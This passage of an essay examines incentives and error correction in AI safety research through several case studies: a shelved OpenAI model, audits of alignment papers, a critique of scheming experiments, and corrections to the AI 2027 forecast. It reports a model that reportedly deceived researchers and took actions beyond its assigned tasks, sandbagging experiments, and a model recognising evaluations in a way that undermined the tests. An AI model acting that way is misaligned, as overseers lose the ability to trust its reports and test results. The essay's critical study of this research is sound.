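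It is better evidence about incentives, because the effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. An employee who can't tell which conversations with METR are allowed will probably say less. Outside evaluators would then miss problems that insiders know about, and might publish a more reassuring report without intending to. OpenAI could reduce this effect by stating exactly what staff may tell an evaluator.

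#### The release that OpenAI shelved

Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had acted on a safety finding against its commercial interest. It had planned to launch a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed in late September that it would not do so because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to press reports summarized by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

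The decision was a sacrifice for OpenAI, because people expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. It shows that commercial pressure doesn't always determine what OpenAI does. What more outsiders can conclude is limited, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, which gave OpenAI some commercial reason to make the same decision. OpenAI had also launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it still had something to sell. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and that failed only on a risk they would never notice. Outsiders also tend to hear about the releases a company cancels, and seldom about worrying findings that it decided to accept.

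### The critics' interests

Critics of the AI safety field also have interests, which differ between groups. Companies and investors gain if the public and lawmakers think the danger is small, since strict rules would cost them money. Fortune (2025) reports that the venture capitalist David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, described public distrust of AI as manufactured. Sacks cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that favor strict regulation or a moratorium and traces much of their money to a few donors. Weiss-Blatt puts those donors' spending on existential risk from AI at more than $1 billion.

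The funders' own figures confirm that funding is concentrated. That doesn't establish that the donors created the public's distrust, because people may distrust AI out of concern for their jobs, their children or their electricity bills. Sacks would need evidence that opinion changed where the money went and stayed the same elsewhere. As a venture capitalist, he also has an obvious interest in the opposite conclusion, so an argument from motive would count against him as much as against the donors.

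Estimates of the money can also be misleading. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* discusses a New York Post article in which the head of Build American AI attacks "AI doomerism". The article, which Pixel Envy calls deceptive, cites a report that a network of donors around Coefficient has already spent $5.9 billion. Coefficient has directed about $7 billion since 2014, but much of that went to other causes, such as preventing malaria. Its own figures for AI safety work for 2024 to 2026 total about $1.5 billion.

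AI ethics researchers compete with safety researchers for grants, students and lawmakers' attention. If people accepted the argument that extinction is a distraction, some of these would shift to ethics. The likely error is judging long-term risks by their effect on this competition, without examining the case for them. Safety researchers face the same temptation when they call present harms minor. In both cases, the evidence mostly shows that researchers stand to gain, not that this sways their judgment. Ethics researchers may also resent the funding imbalance because they sincerely think it does harm, and their behavior would look the same with either motive.

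Taking extinction seriously used to damage an academic's standing. David Krueger says that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Saphra compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. A young professor who was worried about extinction had good reason to keep quiet. This pressure would have made academic opinion look more skeptical than it was, and kept some people from studying the question. The pressure has since weakened. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic", and applications to one large training program for alignment researchers rose about twentyfold in three years, so students may have a reason to sound more worried than they are.

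Skeptical forecasters face a subtler pressure. They build their reputations on questions that resolve within a few years, usually in favor of no dramatic change. A forecaster who puts the chance of extinction at 50% risks looking foolish for decades, while nobody would survive to penalize a low estimate that proved wrong. A low public estimate is therefore safest for a forecaster's reputation, whatever the evidence. Again, this only makes bias possible, and the superforecasters' low estimates may just reflect their usual methods.

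### When an interest should change someone's mind

Showing that someone has an interest in a conclusion does not refute their argument for it. A valid proof in a company-funded paper is still valid, and a donor's wish to reduce extinction risk has no effect on whether the risk exists. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026), who has long worked on building general AI, argues that Coxon was already an AI "doomer" with ties to effective altruism before he joined the labs, and timed his resignation for publicity. Even if all of this is true, it does not affect whether Coxon's argument about self-improving AI is sound.

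Goertzel's point does matter to someone who took the resignation as new evidence. Many people heard that a researcher had become alarmed after seeing what his company was building. If he already held that view when he joined, his alarm is much weaker evidence about what he saw there, and he isn't an independent convert to the view.

Interests matter when people rely on someone's word because they affect how likely that person would be to say the same thing if it were false. Suppose a company would call its model safe 95% of the time if it was safe and 80% of the time if it wasn't. An outsider who starts at 50% should be only 54% confident that the model is safe after hearing this. If the company instead calls the model unsafe, the outsider should be 80% confident that it is unsafe. OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short is therefore more informative than an equally brief statement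 that some other model passed. For the same reason, a safety organization is especially credible when it reports that an earlier warning was exaggerated.

When researchers publish their data and methods, readers don't have to rely as much on trust. The duty to answer challenges, which Rolin and Wray discuss, also helps, because a biased researcher who must respond to good objections will find it harder to keep defending a bad argument. Neither remedy makes up for studies that nobody funded or papers that a company never released.

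Solomon's test is hard to pass in AI because the opposing pressures often act on different claims. Company review mostly affects what people know about present products, while safety donors mostly affect which future dangers get studied. Underreporting problems with present products can't offset excessive worry about future dangers.

The claim that AI will soon be extremely powerful helps companies raise money and helps safety organizations explain why their work is urgent. Because both groups benefit from the claim, an outsider should look especially hard for people with a reason to doubt it. Some of the doubt has come from academics and ethics researchers. But if this shared interest had badly distorted expectations, we would expect forecasts of AI progress to have been too high, and most forecasts, apart from those of company leaders, have been too low.

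## Audits and case studies of error correction

Open data and a duty to answer objections help only if somebody checks the work and the community listens. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), Helen Longino sets out four conditions that a community must meet for criticism to improve its conclusions:

- **Venues:** critics have recognized public places to challenge evidence, methods and assumptions, and the community values this nearly as much as new research.
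- **Uptake:** people answer criticism, and the community's beliefs change over time because of it. Merely tolerating critics isn't enough.
- **Shared standards:** critics and their targets accept some of the same public standards, so a critic can show why an objection matters.
- **Tempered equality of authority:** arguments count whoever makes them. Knowledge and training can earn a person more of a hearing, but money and rank should not.

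AI safety researchers mostly use two kinds of review. In peer review, an editor or conference sends a paper to a few experts, who advise whether to publish it. In forum review, an author posts the work online, as a preprint or on a site such as LessWrong, and anyone can respond.

Forums are better than journals for criticism after publication. A critic's reply appears directly below the original post, while a rebuttal in a journal may take a year and reach few of the people who read the first paper. Peer review has the advantage that somebody reads every submission. A forum post may get 200 comments or none, and having no comments could mean that readers found no mistakes or that nobody looked.

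Uptake of criticism is strong before a journal accepts a paper, because authors need to satisfy the reviewers, but weak afterwards. On a forum, nobody can force an author to reply, but authors can correct a post the same day. Journals also have written standards for methods and statistics, while forum users often have to argue about the standards as well as the result.

Neither journals nor forums clearly do better on equality. Some journals hide authors' names from reviewers, which reduces the effect of rank, but outsiders have no say unless an editor invites them. Forums admit everyone, though votes and reputation strongly affect whose criticism people read.

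### How often anyone checks alignment papers

In July 2026, Navaie reported a pilot study of ten alignment papers, which recorded whether each paper had five features:

| Feature | Papers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses limitations or remaining risk | 9 | 59.6–98.2% |
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 16.8–68.7% |
| Meets the standard for transparency | 1 | 1.8–40.4% |
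| Meets the standard for complete reporting | 1 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Cites independent verification of its central claim | 0 | 0–27.8% |

The intervals show which rates in the wider literature are reasonably compatible with the sample, if it was random. When none of n papers has a feature, the upper limit is

3.84 / (n + 3.84)

which is 27.8% for ten papers. It would fall to about 11% if none of 30 papers had the feature. Navaie is preparing a study of at least 30, with a second coder.

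The intervals don't account for coding errors. Navaie coded all ten papers alone while proposing a code of practice that requires independent verification, which could have biased borderline judgments toward finding verification absent.

The definition of verification is a bigger problem. A paper passed if it cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study (in which people deliberately try to make a system fail). Other teams can seldom replicate a result before publication, so new papers in most fields would probably do badly on this test. The pilot had no comparison group from another field. Looking for later attempts to check three-year-old papers would be more informative.

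Nine papers discussed their limitations, but authors can do that without anyone testing their claims. All four papers on red-teaming and robustness reported worst-case results, while none of the six on interpretability or training models with human feedback did. Looking for the worst case therefore seems to be a habit of particular specialties.

Navaie also audited eight influential papers, published between 2017 and 2023, scoring each one 0, 1 or 2 on each of the proposed code's eight principles. A second coder scored three of the papers and gave the same score 83% of the time. The weighted kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.79. That is good agreement, but it is based on only 24 scores.

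Every paper scored zero for full reporting and for keeping a structured account of uncertainty. Navaie writes that independent verification also scored near zero in all four groups of papers, but the published averages are 0.75, 0, 1 and 1. All four fall short of the full score of 2, but only one is near zero. The discrepancy matters because the lack of verification is Navaie's main finding.

The proposed code would have researchers preregister their studies, report failures, and commission at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim. The requirements would increase with the stakes. Exploratory work would need little more than clear labels on speculation, while claims a company uses to justify releasing a system would have to satisfy all eight principles. Researchers could withhold dangerous details, but a named committee would have to publish a record of the decision and a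 date or condition for reconsidering it. Random audits and replications chosen by lottery would make it risky to comply only on paper.

A laboratory that adopted the code alone would take on burdens that its competitors avoided. Navaie therefore suggests that conferences, funders and regulators require the code, and that funders spend 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets on hostile replications, which try to refute prominent claims. Nobody has yet shown that papers with higher scores are more often right, and the weak link between checklists and replication in social science gives reason to doubt it. The hostile replications would at least test the claims directly.

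### Chimpanzees and scheming models

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticized scheming research by comparing it to the ape language studies of the 1970s. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

The ape language studies ended with an unusually clear correction. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim, and at first thought he was succeeding. When he recorded Nim's sessions and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right ones. Funding for the whole field collapsed after he published this.

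Summerfield and colleagues object that scheming research relies on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its results in exaggerated terms. For example, in an often-repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and deceived them into solving a test meant to keep bots out. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing, which the model could not do. In an experiment on "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did, which is consistent with simply following instructions.

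Summerfield and colleagues suggest a control for experiments in which a model receives conflicting instructions, for example to finish a task no matter what and to let itself be shut down. Researchers could give the model similarly conflicting instructions about which of two desserts to recommend. If the model responds just as inconsistently about dessert, its inconsistency about shutdown is weak evidence of a drive to survive.

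Some of the criticized researchers had already conceded part of this. One study of deception treated its single example as an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how often such behavior happens. That defense is reasonable, because one clear example refutes a company's claim that its model never deceives anyone, however contrived the situation. But an outsider still can't infer from the example how often the model would deceive people in ordinary use.

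Another of the objections is now somewhat weaker. Summerfield and colleagues argued that a model that can tell test transcripts from real conversations does not necessarily know when it is being tested itself. Claude 4.6's remarks about being evaluated undermined Apollo Research's tests, and they are much closer to the evidence Summerfield and colleagues wanted.

The TaskRabbit story was more than two years old when the critique appeared. The critique's effect is hard to measure because it mostly challenged interpretations, which left the original researchers few figures to correct. More scheming studies with control conditions would be a good sign, but Summerfield and colleagues noted that researchers had already begun adding such conditions.

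### The AI 2027 timeline model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks. A technical supplement modeled when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. The group said hundreds of people had reviewed the text, though some saw only parts of it.

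One outsider, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, then went through the model's code. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, concentrated on its "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that AI completes with 80% reliability. The model started at 15 minutes. In the version that its two main forecasters each thought about 40% likely, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

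4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

so the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, wherever it starts. An AI that could initially manage only 15-nanosecond tasks would reach 15 minutes after 44 months, and tasks of any length a month later. The forecasters had given no range of uncertainty for the 10%, although the result depends heavily on it.

The AI Futures Project had also publicized a graph of its prediction that did not come from the model. The supplement fitted a curve to scores on a research benchmark, but the code never used the curve. The model assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research. When run backward, it implied that progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters thought AI assistance had sped up progress in algorithms by only 3% to 30%.

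titotal posted the critique on June 19, less than three months after AI 2027 appeared. By comparison, the programming errors in Weisberg and Muldoon's peer-reviewed simulation lasted six years before anyone published a correction. But this critic had at first intended to ignore AI 2027 and looked into it only because it kept spreading. A less popular forecast with the same faults might never have found such a careful reader.

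Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked the critique for factual errors before publication. He and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo then accepted several criticisms, promised to correct the graph, dropped one of their arguments and paid a $500 bounty. After finding the missing figure elsewhere in the supplement, titotal also made a correction and apologized for having called the omission a falsehood.

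The two sides disagreed about standards. The critic wanted either a good match with past data or a strong theoretical reason for each part of the model. Lifland and Kokotajlo defended using their judgment where data were missing, and argued that an imperfect model was better than none. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the substance of the critique but said the critique sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. It also objected to the word "bad" in the critique's title.

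The forecasts changed over the following months. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the year by which each man thought it 50% likely that AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| Date of forecast | Lifland | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2031 | 2028 |
| July–August 2025 | 2033 | End of 2029 |
| January 2026 | 2035 | End of 2030 |

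Lifland attributes his July change partly to corrections to the model, which the group then replaced. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had. Most of that change came from better modeling of how AI speeds up AI research, and less from new evidence. Critics had already questioned that part of the old model, and in June Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that they hadn't had time to look closely at the criticism and that their assumption seemed reasonable. The criticism had correctly identified a part that needed improvement, though it may not have caused the revision.

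Newspapers reported the new forecasts as a retreat from a confident prediction of doom in 2027. The AI Futures Project objects that none of its members had been confident about 2027. Several articles had compared the old model's most likely year with a midpoint from the new one, which exaggerated the change.

A flaw in a forecast's reasoning is also weak evidence that events will go the other way. Without the assumed research speedups, the disputed curve would have taken the time horizon from 15 minutes to about two hours in a year, compared with about 50 minutes under METR's long-run trend of doubling every seven months. METR's result in spring 2026 was 3 hours and 6 minutes. With the speedups included, one forecaster's central figures implied a time horizon of a month and a half by the middle of 2026, far too fast. The critique was right that the model had little support, but anyone who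 took it as a reason to expect slow progress would have been wrong.

### A question that changed its meaning

Later in 2025, titotal helped correct the first report from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The report stated that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of what had happened.

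These can be very different numbers. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 30% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it otherwise. The expert's forecast for the panel should be

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41%

Nobody can work back from the 41% to the 30% without knowing what the expert thinks of the panel.

Another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, found the error within days of the report's release. The Forecasting Research Institute quickly accepted Bouchard's smaller point that respondents were choosing the best match among three scenarios, but it did not at first acknowledge the error. After raising it several times, Bouchard asked titotal to take over, expecting titotal's reputation and mathematical skill to be more persuasive. The institute changed the wording by December 2, about two weeks after Bouchard first raised the problem.

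The forum did well on speed and uptake but less well on equality of authority, because the argument made more progress once a better-known person made it. The argument had also become clearer by then, so reputation may not explain all of the difference.

The correction could not repair the data. At least one superforecaster admitted answering as if the question asked for a probability, and nobody knows how many others did. The institute said the error had no large effect on the report's main findings, which is plausible, since this was one of 18 questions.

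### Abandoned methods and failed predictions

Researchers sometimes find their own approach disappointing. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, tools that break down a model's internal activity into features that researchers hope people can recognize. In March 2025, about eight months after releasing a large public collection of these tools, the team reported that they were worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team said it would give research on them lower priority.

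To its credit, the team published a result that made its own earlier work look less useful. Outsiders still can't be sure it was right to pull back from the tools, which might be more useful for exploring a model when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for. If every laboratory had dropped them after one team's poor results, the field would have repeated the mistake of Zollman's medical researchers, who gave up the better treatment too early.

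Critics of the AI safety field have also made predictions that failed. In January 2022 LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Little more than a year later, OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly. LeCun continued to argue that language models lack a proper understanding of the physical world, which was consistent because the table was only an example meant to illustrate that view. But the failed prediction is a reason to discount similar claims about what such models will never do.

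The economist Bryan Caplan is skeptical enough about AI catastrophe to have bet Yudkowsky that AI won't wipe out humanity by 2030. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on one of his midterms, he also bet that no AI would get As on five out of six of his exams by 2029. GPT-4 got an A in March. Caplan graded the exam himself and announced the result on his blog. He then gave GPT-4 a new exam, in case it had seen answers to the old one, and it got another A. This is a good example of a skeptic checking his own prediction and publishing an unwelcome result, though it doesn't oblige him to change his mind about extinction.

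### What a count of corrections can show

The number of errors a community corrects does not by itself show how reliable it is, because that number depends both on how many errors people make and on what share of them somebody finds and admits. A field that makes 100 errors and corrects 30 of them publishes as many corrections as a field that makes 30 errors and corrects them all.

The number of corrections also depends on attention. AI 2027 received more corrections than most forecasts partly because so many people read it. It also published its code and offered money to people who found mistakes, and it would be perverse to count the resulting corrections against it. A group that publishes only a date, without a model, gives critics hardly anything to correct.

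Corrections also differ in importance. The panel's report needed new wording in three places, while the AI Futures Project replaced its whole model, yet the panel's correction would rank as larger in a simple count. More useful measures are how long a serious error lasted, whether its authors or somebody else found it, and whether their conclusions changed afterwards. Even with these measures, the cases people remember leave out errors that nobody noticed.

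### Estimating the errors that nobody has found

Two reviewers who work separately can give some idea of how many errors remain. Suppose one finds 12 errors in a report, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer caught 6 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests that the second catches about half of all errors. If 10 is about half, the total is about 20:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

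Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about 4 of the estimated 20 remain. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. With numbers this small, chance could easily produce an estimate of 20 even if the true total were 25.

The method assumes that an error which one reviewer finds is no easier than any other for the second to find. In practice, some errors are obvious and others are hard for everybody. Suppose a report has 40 errors. Ten are easy, and each reviewer has an 80% chance of catching any one of them. The other 30 require knowledge that neither reviewer has much of, and each has only a 10% chance of catching any one of those. On average, each reviewer finds 8 easy errors and 3 hard ones, and 6.7 errors are on both lists. The estimate is then

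11 × 11 / 6.7 = 18

The reviewers have found about 15 errors between them, so they would conclude that about 3 remain. In fact about 25 do.

In general, if a report has N errors, the method gives roughly

N × p₁ × p₂ / p₁₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of all errors that each reviewer finds, and p₁₂ is the share that both find. When the reviewers are independent, p₁₂ equals p₁ × p₂ and the estimate is correct. When they notice and miss the same things, p₁₂ is larger and the estimate is too low. If there are errors that neither could ever notice, the formula leaves them out completely.

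Something like this happened with AI 2027. Before the critique appeared, a Reddit user had already changed the starting time horizon to 15 nanoseconds and found that the model still predicted superhuman coders within about a decade. *The practical value of flawed models* had also examined the code and set the probability of the strange curve to about zero, but missed many of the problems that titotal later found. All three reviewers noticed the curve, probably because it was the easiest fault to see. If everything the other two found was also on titotal's list, the formula would imply that nothing was left to find. But titotal had examined only one part of the research behind AI 2027, and the reviewers' agreement about that part is not evidence about the rest.

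The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer checks the code and the other checks the historical data, they may have only one error in common, and the estimate becomes 12 × 10 / 1 = 120. But reviewers in a close-knit field usually have similar training and read the same material, so their result is better treated as a minimum. The same applies if both reviewers ask the same language model for help.

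Organizers could avoid relying on overlap by planting errors. If they add 10 and the reviewers find 6 of those along with 18 real ones, the reviewers are catching about 60%, and the report had about 30 real errors. But organizers can plant only the kinds of error they can think of, so this doesn't reveal a blind spot they share with the reviewers.
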